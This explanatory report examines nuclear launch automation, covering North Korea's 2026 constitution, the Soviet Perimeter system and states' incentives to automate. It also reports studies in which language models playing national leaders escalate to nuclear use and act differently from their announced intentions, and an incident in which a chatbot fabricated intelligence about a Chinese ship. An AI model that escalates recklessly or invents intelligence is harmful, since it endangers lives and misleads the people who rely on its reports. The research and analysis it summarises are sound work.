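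The confusion began within days of the text's release. Journalists saw the text at the unification ministry on 6 May, according to News 1st's *North Korea Grants Kim Command Over Nuclear Forces* (2026). The next day the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's spy agency, briefed a parliamentary committee behind closed doors. The Korea Times' *N. Korea dials down hostility toward Seoul in revised constitution* (2026) led with the finding that the North had softened its language about the South. The Asia Business Daily's *NIS* reported that two lawmakers who relayed the briefing also mentioned Kim's authority over nuclear weapons.

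The error probably arose when journalists used the older nuclear policy law to explain the constitution's new Article 89. *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, which Bulin based on a Korea JoongAng Daily report, describes Article 89 and then quotes the automatic clause, correctly attributing it to the nuclear policy law. Its headline, however, puts the automatic strike in the constitution.

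Fox News made the same mistake in the body of its 9 May story. Citing the Telegraph, *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) presented the words of the 2022 clause as an "updated provision" of the constitution that would apply if an enemy assassinated Kim. An agency story published the same day, *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (The News International, 2026), also reported a change to the constitution but attributed the quoted words to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law.

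The quoted words date from 2022 and concern an attack on the command system, not the death of one man. The Fox story presented them in the context of the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, earlier in 2026. That killing may have influenced Article 89, but it happened years after the quoted clause was written.

North Korea published the constitution on Naenara, an official website, in November 2026. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, found that the published text confirmed the changes reported earlier. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, cites a South Korean newspaper's finding that this text matches the ministry's copy. North Korea Leadership Watch's translation contains no order for an automatic strike in the chapter on national defence or the articles on Kim's office.

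Cha and Han read the law and the constitution together and conclude that North Korea has arranged for nuclear war to start automatically if an enemy attacks its leadership. Reading the two together is legitimate, but the conclusion is their interpretation, and the constitution alone would not support it.

### Did delegation begin in 2026?

Analysts disagree about whether Article 89 changed how North Korea would fight. The *Quick Take* from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, argues that it very probably did not. It says Article 89 publicises in broad terms what the country already planned to do in a war or after a decapitation strike, and that the 2022 law had already provided for others to take over launch authority.

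The Institute for the Study of War describes Article 89 as the first time that North Korea had mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command. Its analysts suggest that Kim's sole control over launches had come to look like a weakness that an enemy could exploit with a single precise strike. They also link the article to the spread of nuclear weapons across more launchers, since a unit hiding in a remote area may lose contact with the capital.

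The wording of the 2022 law supports the institute's reading. The third clause does not mention delegation, and Lee considers it excessive to read any delegation into it, in advance or otherwise. This weakens 38 North's argument that the law proves launch authority could already pass to others. But the law did refer to a plan "decided in advance", so some arrangement for the loss of central command probably existed by 2022, at least on paper.

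Outside experts had expected delegation for years, though none of them had seen an order for it. Jeong, in slides for the Korean Nuclear Society that appear to date from 2021, judged that North Korea would give launch authority to nuclear unit commanders because it feared being disarmed by a first strike. SIPRI noted in its 2023 yearbook that shorter-range nuclear weapons raised the question of whether Kim had predelegated authority to battlefield commanders.

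38 North is therefore probably right that the planning is older than the constitution, although the public admission is new. The Institute for the Study of War concedes that it is unclear whether Kim is willing to delegate in practice. But by August 2026 it was writing that North Korea "is adopting" a more delegative structure, a stronger claim than an optional constitutional power can support.

38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) warns policymakers against treating the constitutional changes as purely symbolic. One practical consequence is that, if Kim delegates his authority, the people who receive it can cite the constitution for their right to use it. Acting without the leader's approval is dangerous in North Korea, so this could make officers more willing to obey an order that does not come from Kim himself.

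Delegation to a central body would solve only part of Kim's problem. Lee guesses that the command organisation consists of senior party, state and military figures. If they meet in the same bunkers as Kim, one attack could kill them all, and if they survive, they still have to get orders to the missile units. For this reason, the Institute for the Study of War calls the option to delegate probably necessary but insufficient.

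### The system behind the promise

North Korea calls its nuclear management system the "nuclear trigger". Cha and Han date the concept to 2023 and describe a system that controls the whole process from Kim's instruction to the use of a weapon. Because the process begins with Kim's instruction, it is an ordinary chain of command. They do not describe sensors that detect an attack or a procedure that starts when Kim stops answering, although they place the system in the same line of policy as the automatic clause.

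Lee thinks a planning department within the command organisation would send unlocking codes directly to launch units. If the missiles need such codes, officers outside the capital or a machine must be able to supply them once the leaders are dead. North Korea has not disclosed whether it has arranged for either.

North Korea's early-warning sensors are weak. Lee compares them with Pakistan's and infers that a national committee would make nuclear decisions in both countries, because neither has the information needed to run a command centre like the American one. Weak sensors make it difficult to launch on warning, and they give Kim a reason to prepare to retaliate after an attack has begun. They would also make it hard for a machine or an officer to tell what was happening.

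North Korea's launchers are better documented than its command system. In April 2022 it announced plans to operate nuclear weapons from frontline artillery units, according to The Asia Business Daily. In August 2026 it carried out at least three missile tests, the last on 20 August, when it fired about ten short-range missiles that flew 300 to 320 kilometres. South Korea's defence minister thought they were probably 600-millimetre rockets, which can carry nuclear warheads. South Korean military intelligence expects the North to deploy its newer systems near the border.

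Firing many rockets in one day is useful practice for crews, but it does not show how they received the order or whether they could have fired without one. State media did not report any of the August launches, so there is no official account of what the crews were rehearsing.

South Korea cannot disarm the North with one strike if launchers are dispersed and moving around the countryside, but the more they move, the more likely they are to lose contact with Pyongyang. South Korean forces could also reach frontline units early in a war. These are strong reasons to let field commanders launch on their own, but Kim would have to trust each of them not to misuse that power.

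North Korea's stated military plans include artificial intelligence but do not link it to nuclear launch. At the ruling party's congress in February 2026, Kim directed the development of AI and space technology for national defence. Article 60 of the new constitution commits the state to developing defence science and technology but does not mention AI. The Institute for the Study of War expects North Korea to keep working on AI along with missiles, unmanned systems and cyber warfare, but reports no plan to let AI assess an attack or order a launch.

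### A machine, a standing order or a warning

The 2022 clause doesn't specify, in English or Korean, who or what launches the strike. "Automatically" could describe a machine that fires when its conditions are met. It could also mean that officers must fire without a further order, or the clause could be mostly a bluff.

Lee thinks the clause probably refers to a machine like Perimeter. He takes Perimeter to be fully automatic, but Surikov and Danilevich said the Soviet leadership had rejected a fully automatic version. Lee also describes a North Korean equivalent as a long-term aim that depends on the country's technology, so he does not claim that one existed in 2022.

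A machine that carried out the clause as written would be harder to build than Perimeter in one respect. Perimeter's sensors detect nuclear explosions, but South Korea's plans rely on conventional weapons. The machine would have to distinguish a conventional attack on the command system from an industrial explosion or a failed power supply, and then determine whether the system was in danger. North Korea could simplify the task by treating a loss of contact with Pyongyang as proof of an attack, but the machine would then launch whenever the equipment failed.

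The standing order fits the evidence better. Ankit Panda, an American nuclear weapons specialist, told Reuters in 2022 that the clause might mean a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim died. An "operation plan decided in advance" is an ordinary way to prepare people for when nobody can give them new instructions, and it requires no special technology. Article 89 also provides for authority to pass to a body of people, which would be unnecessary if a machine could already do the job. The arrangement is predelegation, regardless of the law's wording, if officers in the field judge for themselves that the condition holds.

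The clause is also plainly a warning, since a government that wanted only to prepare its own officers could have given them the plan in secret. Davenport sees it as a way to deter an attack on the leaders by showing that such an attack would not neutralise the weapons. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* similarly describes the law's wider conditions for nuclear use as a signal meant to deter operations against the leadership and important military sites.

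The promise is most likely a public warning backed by some kind of standing order, without a machine that can launch weapons on its own. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on the wording of two documents and the absence of any visible automated system, and North Korea could hide a simple one.

A standing order would still be dangerous. Suppose the commander of a mobile launcher loses radio contact during a crisis and hears explosions in the distance. South Korean missiles may have hit the command system, or the radio may have failed during an artillery exchange. The commander has no satellite data to show which happened, and the law calls for an immediate strike. When Petrov had doubts in 1983, he could telephone his superiors, but this officer might be unable to reach anyone.

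## Do these systems use modern AI?

As far as public evidence shows, no nuclear state uses modern AI to decide on or order a launch. Perimeter follows conditions that Soviet engineers wrote, and a standing order of the kind North Korea probably relies on needs no computer. Some of the confusion comes from the term "AI". Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that neither Perimeter nor the Soviet false alarm of 1983 involved AI, but elsewhere in the article he calls programs built from if/then rules "rule-based AI systems".

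### One signal, three kinds of software

Public debate often conflates rule-based automation, machine learning for a narrow task, and *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, which reason in language. Suppose an infrared satellite records a bright spot above an enemy missile field, and the spot grows brighter for a minute.

A rule-based program might raise an alarm if a spot of light stays brighter than a set level for thirty seconds and moves as a rising missile would. It gives a false alarm when something its programmers did not foresee, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds, meets those conditions. The program will repeat the mistake whenever the same signal returns, but engineers can find the condition responsible and change it.

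A machine-learning classifier has no such list of conditions. Engineers give it many recordings labelled as launches or as something else, and training adjusts the program until its output matches the labels. Given the bright spot, it might report a 97 per cent probability of a launch. Horowitz points out that no large collection of data from real nuclear attacks exists, so engineers would have to train the classifier on simulated ones. A real signal may differ from the simulations in ways nobody anticipated, and the classifier may still report 97 per cent. An enemy could also design a signal to fool it.

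A frontier model would more likely receive the alert in words, along with intelligence reports and recent news, and write an assessment. It might point out that the other country had announced a satellite launch for that morning, information the other two programs would not have. But it might also invent the announcement, or reach a different conclusion when asked again. Because its errors come with reasons and in fluent prose, they can be harder to notice than a strange number on a screen.

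### Where the known systems belong

The Soviet warning software of 1983 was rule-based, and so is Perimeter, as far as anyone has confirmed. Machine learning is now moving into missile detection, at least in the United States. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a broader system called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It is to combine radar, satellite images, video and classified reports, and display results within five seconds of receiving the data.

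The DIU tool would produce alerts with confidence scores, for analysts or for "automated workflows". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the project in missile defence, where crews have to decide quickly which targets to fire scarce interceptors at. The tool is not a nuclear launch system, but its alerts could reach the people who assess a nuclear attack, because missile defence and nuclear warning need much of the same information.

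There is less to report about frontier AI. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) says that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued on using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September, warns that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. It names no country that has given an AI model a role in ordering a launch.

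In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that the American defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

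This evidence is strongest for the United States. Russia and North Korea disclose much less than the Pentagon does, and a military would probably leave its most sensitive nuclear projects out of published requests. Horowitz calls the evidence on how militaries will put AI into nuclear systems "nascent" at best.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Much of the recent alarm about AI and nuclear war comes from experiments in which language models play national leaders. The best-known, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), was run at King's College London and set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One of the two invented countries had better technology but weaker conventional forces than its rival, whose leader was willing to take risks.

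Both players moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and told only the side that had the accident.

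In 95 per cent of the games, at least one player reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes rather than an all-out attack on the enemy's homeland. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical use | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
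|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme nuclear moves, and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in only 17 per cent of its open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline.

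Some of the coverage overstated these results. AI Frontiers quotes a New York Post headline that called the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and says the headline is accurate. Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot support that comparison. The 95 per cent figure is a share of games, not of decisions. It appears to count any game with a move at or above the tactical level, and some of the higher levels are only threats, so fewer games may have included an actual nuclear strike.

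Earlier experiments also found that models escalate. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

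A study using a different method found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about what a state should do. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers about escalation. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

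Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If a model chose nuclear use on 2 per cent of moves, and each move were independent, nearly half of such games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). The rest of the gap probably comes from the studies' designs. Payne's models were trying to win a long contest, often against a deadline, while Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time.

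Other changes to the setup also alter the results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and concrete scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to be used when one side was about to lose the regional war, and their use usually stayed limited. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models play a simple game and varied only the language. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine took part when Touchent presented the same choice as a move in an academic game.

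These experiments are useful for judging a model as an adviser. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A staff officer who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might differ.

The games cannot show how likely a real command system is to launch. They give the model the leader's authority, which Payne says nobody is proposing to do. They also leave out the sensors, codes and officers between a recommendation and a launch. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they used.

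### Mistakes that come from the confusion

Perimeter is weak evidence that states will trust frontier AI with nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders had to trust a short list of conditions that engineers could explain and test one at a time, and nobody can write such a list for a frontier model. The General Staff also seems to have rejected the fully automatic trigger, even though its rules were simple. Perimeter does show that fear of decapitation can lead a state to let a machine judge whether its leaders are still in command.

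A state far behind in AI can still build a dangerous automatic system. Soviet engineers designed Perimeter with the electronics of the 1970s. Keeping advanced chips out of North Korea may slow its work on AI, but would do little to stop it from building a similar system. A poor state's version could also be more dangerous than a rich state's, because it would probably have worse sensors and fewer independent ways to check them.

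AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand nuclear launch to machines, partly because AI is easy to deceive and has no past nuclear wars to learn from. This generalizes too quickly from AI to all machines. The lack of training data is a good reason to distrust a learned system, but a rule-based system needs none. The article's other main argument, that political leaders will not give up so important a decision, is more relevant because it applies to any machine.

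### Advice without authority

A model can influence the person who has the power to launch without having that power itself. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false.

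Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

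The report in this episode looked like ordinary intelligence, and its readers treated it that way. Nobody had to follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, which AI Frontiers argues leaders would not do blindly. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, contrasts the episode with the usual picture of a human in the loop, an officer like Petrov who doubts the computer. Unlike the report's readers, Petrov knew that his warning came from a machine.

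Suppose an officer in Petrov's position also puts the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent, but has just read a report that the enemy is preparing to strike. Suppose too that such reports are three times as likely to appear before a real attack as at other times (the number is invented). The officer should then raise the estimate to 75 per cent. If a chatbot made up the report, the officer has reasoned correctly from false evidence.

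Officials caught the mistake about the ship, and a false report alone would not make satellites and radar show incoming missiles. But those officials had time to check the original intelligence, and a president facing a missile warning might not. Shanahan warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in their information. He wants governments to examine the conventional sensors and intelligence systems that inform nuclear decisions, as well as the command system.

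A weaker nuclear state might find an AI adviser especially attractive, because it can download a capable language model but has to build its own satellites and radars. DeepSeek's model, which anyone can download, was the least consistent on escalation of the eight that Jensen and colleagues tested. It mixed nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations on 42 per cent of the prompts. Across all eight models, 31 per cent of recommendations to North Korea were for nuclear threats or nuclear use, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may reflect the countries' real strategies rather than bias.

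## Why might an insecure nuclear state accept a riskier machine?

A state that doubts its ability to retaliate has more to gain from automation than one that is sure of it, so it may accept a less reliable machine. Horowitz and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2019. They expected governments with secure forces to see little benefit in further automation, and governments with vulnerable forces to consider automating warning, the choice of targets or even launch. In 2026 Horowitz applied the idea to modern AI, arguing that the more a state trusts its second strike, the less likely it is, all else being equal, to use AI in ways that could speed up escalation. He treats this as an open empirical question because militaries have barely begun to put AI into nuclear systems.

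### Two kinds of weakness

Under the hypothesis, a state may be insecure because its arsenal is vulnerable or because its conventional forces are inferior. Many states have both problems, but each creates a need for a different kind of machine.

A state with a vulnerable arsenal fears that a first strike would destroy its missiles or cut them off from its leaders. It wants faster warning, or a way to get a launch order through after its leaders are dead, such as a dead-hand system.

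A state with inferior conventional forces fears losing a war before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. The United States was once in this position in Europe, and the Eisenhower administration planned to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger armies with nuclear weapons. Perimeter would be little use to a country whose army was being driven back, because the system launches only after nuclear explosions. To help, a machine would have to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, as North Korea threatened to do in its 2022 law.

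Military robots could make this second weakness worse. Horowitz and colleagues cite two Russian strategists who wrote in 2009 that robotic systems might one day have as much effect on the battlefield as nuclear weapons. But robots could also help the weaker side, because much of the technology comes from commercial companies and spreads quickly. A state that could defend itself with cheap drones might rely less on its nuclear weapons.

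Conventional weakness also makes a state's nuclear arsenal more vulnerable when its enemy can destroy nuclear weapons with conventional ones. South Korea's Kill Chain is meant to do this to North Korea, whose army and air defences are outdated.

### The decision as an inequality

Suppose a government believes that a machine would lower the yearly probability of an attack from p₀ to p₁, but would add a yearly probability *a* of accidental nuclear war. Call the loss from an attack L(attack) and the loss from an accidental war L(accident). The government gains from automating if

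(p₀ − p₁) × L(attack) > *a* × L(accident)

If the two losses are equal, the state should accept any added accident risk smaller than the fall in the risk of attack. If it expects the machine to halve a 2 per cent yearly risk of attack, it would accept an added accident risk of up to 1 per cent a year, whereas a state that expects the same halving from 0.05 per cent would accept only up to 0.025 per cent, one-fortieth as much. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

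An accident risk of 1 per cent a year is high, because it adds up to almost 10 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). It also leaves the first state no safer than before, since the rise of one percentage point in accident risk cancels the equal fall in attack risk.

The inequality depends on what the government believes, and its beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the first state's true yearly risk of attack was only 0.05 per cent. Building a machine with a 1 per cent accident risk would then raise its total yearly risk of nuclear war roughly twentyfold, to about 1.03 per cent. The government may also misjudge the machine. Horowitz argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and that their expectations match its real performance only with experience. A frightened government that buys early could therefore both overestimate the threat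 and underestimate the accident risk.

The added accident risk also depends on what the state would do without the machine. A dead hand adds danger if the state would otherwise wait for confirmation of an attack, but it might reduce danger if the state would launch on warning, because it lets leaders wait. Former Soviet officers explained Perimeter this way.

This calculation leaves out harm to other countries, so a machine that is a reasonable choice for the state that builds it can still be bad for the world. An accidental launch would devastate the country it hit, and probably its neighbours, but a government concerned only with its own losses would ignore this. Suppose an attack would destroy one country and an accidental war would destroy two. Counting both countries equally doubles the loss from an accident, so the highest accident risk the state should accept falls from 1 per cent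 to 0.5 per cent.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Insecurity also makes a government fear a missed warning more than a false alarm. A government whose submarines would survive a surprise attack could miss the warning, lose some missiles and still retaliate. If an enemy can reach all of its missiles, it could lose the whole arsenal after one missed warning.

China is the best-documented example of this fear. In 2018 Lora Saalman analysed 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026) reports that these writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly looking for ways to prevent false negatives. Horowitz and colleagues, who also draw on Saalman's work, add that China was investing in AI decision aids partly to recognise a disarming attack sooner.

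The relative severity of the two errors determines how sure a government must be before it launches. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, F the loss from launching on a false alarm, and M the loss from failing to launch during a real attack. Launching has the lower expected loss if *q* is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If a missed attack is a quarter as bad as a mistaken launch, the government needs to be more than 80 per cent sure. If a missed attack is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. By this rule, a government relying on Petrov's 1983 estimate of about 50 per cent would launch only in the second case.

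It is hard to see why a missed attack would be four times as bad, though. Retaliation does not save a country already under attack, while a launch on a false alarm would probably bring destruction on a country that was safe. A quick response is valuable mainly because the prospect of it might deter an attack. A government might therefore want its enemies to expect a quick response, but still hesitate when an alarm came.

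Researchers at the Chinese air force's early-warning academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and proposed technical remedies. But Richter and Tom find few proposals for political or procedural safeguards, which would slow the response. A director at the missile force's equipment research academy even won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

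Richter and Tom also worry about Chinese research on merging data from several sensors into a single automated assessment. Merging can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, but it can also make it hard to tell whether two independent systems agreed, which American practice requires. An operator with only minutes to decide might see a high confidence score without learning that it came almost entirely from a faulty satellite. They caution that China's rules are secret, so the published research is only indirect evidence of them.

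### Could a stronger rival find the missiles?

Better surveillance by a rival could make a state feel less secure even if the rival had no plan to attack. Mobile launchers survive by hiding under bridges, in tunnels and beneath netting, and by moving at night or under cloud. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think tank told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software trained to recognise launchers could search this material faster and shrink the area an attacker would have to bomb.

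Faster tracking would leave an attacker a much smaller area to search, as a rough calculation shows. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whose argument Horowitz and colleagues examine, assume that satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft helping. At an assumed 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could travel up to 16 kilometres between passes, so the attacker would have to search a circle of about 800 square kilometres. If satellites passed every six minutes, the circle would shrink to about 50 square kilometres. The launcher could also move further while the attacking missile was in flight.

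The attacker also has to destroy every launcher at nearly the same moment. Suppose it has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and hitting each one. It would then have only an 8 per cent chance of destroying all fifty launchers in a force of that size (0.95⁵⁰), but a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten in a smaller force. A small nuclear power therefore has more reason than Russia to fear better tracking.

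Countermeasures can be cheap. A poor state can string netting over its roads, build decoy launchers or drive the real ones faster. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who was interviewed with Winter-Levy, pointed out that decoys give the attacker more vehicles to watch and make it less certain of each detection. Each side would keep adapting to the other, and the attacker might sometimes be ahead.

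Submarines are harder to find than launchers. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided because neither crew heard the other. AI could help find them by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of the faint wakes they leave on the surface. Horowitz and colleagues explain why this would still not make a disarming strike possible. An attacker has to detect a submarine, confirm what it is, keep track of it, and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. Small underwater drones have limited batteries and short-range sensors, so an attacker would need enormous numbers of them. Drones also have trouble reporting what they find, because underwater communication is slow and works only over short distances.

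An attacker needs fewer sensors to track submarines that have to pass through narrow straits. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. It still could not have destroyed all of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces at once. But a country whose nuclear forces were little more than a few noisy submarines would be more vulnerable.

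Imperfect surveillance may frighten the weaker side more than it tempts the stronger one. An attacker would want to be almost certain of success, because one surviving submarine could destroy many of the attacker's cities, while a much smaller chance of being disarmed may alarm the defender. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a government that believes its deterrent is in danger may raise its alert level or delegate launch authority, whether or not the belief is true.

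### Cheaper and safer ways to retaliate

Even without a dead hand, an insecure state can take some measures to protect its missiles and others to protect its ability to order a launch.

| Measure | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile missiles | The weapons | Launchers can lose contact with the capital |
| Missile submarines | The weapons | They cost a lot and are hard to reach by radio |
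| Buried command posts | The leaders | An enemy can still cut their communications |
| Predelegation to officers | The launch order | An officer may misuse the authority or misread events |
| Dead-hand system | The launch order | Faulty sensors or communications may set it off |

These measures reduce the value of automation in the inequality. If mobile missiles cut the state's feared risk of attack from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, a machine that halves the remaining risk removes only 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. The state should then accept at most a tenth of the accident risk it would have accepted before, so a machine that seemed reasonable when its missiles were fixed may no longer be justified.

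Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. A surprise attack on a state's leaders is less of a threat if they, or people authorised to replace them, are already in such a bunker. But whoever is in the bunker still needs working links to the state's forces.

Britain has a human alternative to a dead hand. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a submarine commander who judges that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. Like Perimeter, this system is meant to work when the leadership is dead. The submarine's crew can take time to check whether Britain still exists because an enemy would struggle to find them, but officers in a truck near the border might not have that time.

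Such letters would suit some weaker states badly. Submarines are expensive, and a ruler who fears a coup may be unwilling to trust officers with the authority to launch. A dead hand is probably most attractive to a government that can neither hide its weapons for long nor trust the people who operate them.

A state might also automate the weapon instead of the launch decision. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that drones could give less powerful nuclear states a cheaper alternative to crewed bombers. Unarmed drones have already flown for 80 hours, so a government could keep some nuclear-armed ones in the air, safe from a strike on its bases. But cheap drones would be easier to shoot down, and no crew would be on board to keep control of the weapon if something went wrong. Even an advanced military can lose a drone over hostile territory, as the United States did when one of its stealth drones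 came down in Iran in 2011.

### Militaries want weapons that work

Horowitz raises a serious objection to his own hypothesis. Militaries want systems that work, and a machine that might start a war by mistake does not. Modern forces test their equipment, and the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the US military. Commanders also like to keep full control of their most destructive weapons. Horowitz concludes that, in theory, a military that fears decapitation may be more likely to fully automate its warning systems, but that this is less likely in practice.

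The objection is weaker for insecure states. A secure state worries mostly that a nuclear weapon will fire when it should not, but an insecure state also worries that its weapons will never fire because its commanders are dead. Engineers may find this second failure easier to fix, because they can test whether a rocket transmits a launch order but cannot stage a real nuclear attack to see whether the sensors recognise it.

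Soviet history offers some support for each side. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared a decapitation strike, but its General Staff probably rejected the fully automatic trigger.

### A dead hand for a strong power

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed a dead hand for the United States, which should be one of the last states to want one if insecurity drives states to automate. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. A submarine-launched missile already takes only about 15 minutes to reach the United States, and a RAND engineer they quoted said a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

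Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would approve responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, choose among those responses and order the launch. This goes further than Perimeter, which in the usual account leaves the final decision to duty officers. They acknowledged that AI often fails and that it could not learn by repetition in a nuclear war. They ended by writing that their main concern was the shrinking time for a decision rather than the choice of solution.

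They also considered a stronger second strike, with missiles on roads and railways, which would let the president absorb an attack before responding. They objected that this would require radically changing a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, and that it would mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But once an attack had begun, a dead hand would not save those people either. The argument also gives too little weight to American submarines on patrol, which can retaliate however quickly enemy missiles arrive.

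The proposal shows that people in a strong state can also feel insecure, but it did not become policy. O'Brien (2019) replied the next month in *Whither Skynet?* that the idea "should remain a dead issue". According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, senior military leaders were also sceptical, including the director of the Pentagon's AI centre. The CSIS commentary accepted that the proposal might be right about the problem but rejected its solution. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts for a state with a secure second strike.

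### What China and Pakistan have done

China relied for decades on a small arsenal and worried about its survival, but it is not known to have built a dead hand. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China has automated retaliation. In 2021 an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation, though the article does not prove that China has no such system.

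China has mostly invested in the alternatives. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes command posts underground, on the road or in the air. Nuclear strike orders would probably go from the top military commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. A 2018 Tsinghua University report gave stronger missile silos as an example of how to protect a second strike against AI. An uncertain chance of retaliation may also be enough to deter an enemy. AI Frontiers points out that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700.

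China has been more willing to take risks with early warning. It has built radars and infrared satellites that could let it launch before incoming warheads explode. The Jamestown Foundation argues that this move towards launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process the data from these sensors. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) says that a state afraid of falling behind may diversify its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning, and China has done some of both.

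The timing fits the hypothesis less well. China has moved towards launch on warning while its arsenal has grown, although a larger arsenal should have made it more secure and less willing to take risks. One explanation is that China had long felt insecure but could not afford the necessary satellites and radars until it was richer. Another is that it sees American capabilities improving as fast as its own. Insecurity alone does not predict when a state will automate, because the state also needs the means.

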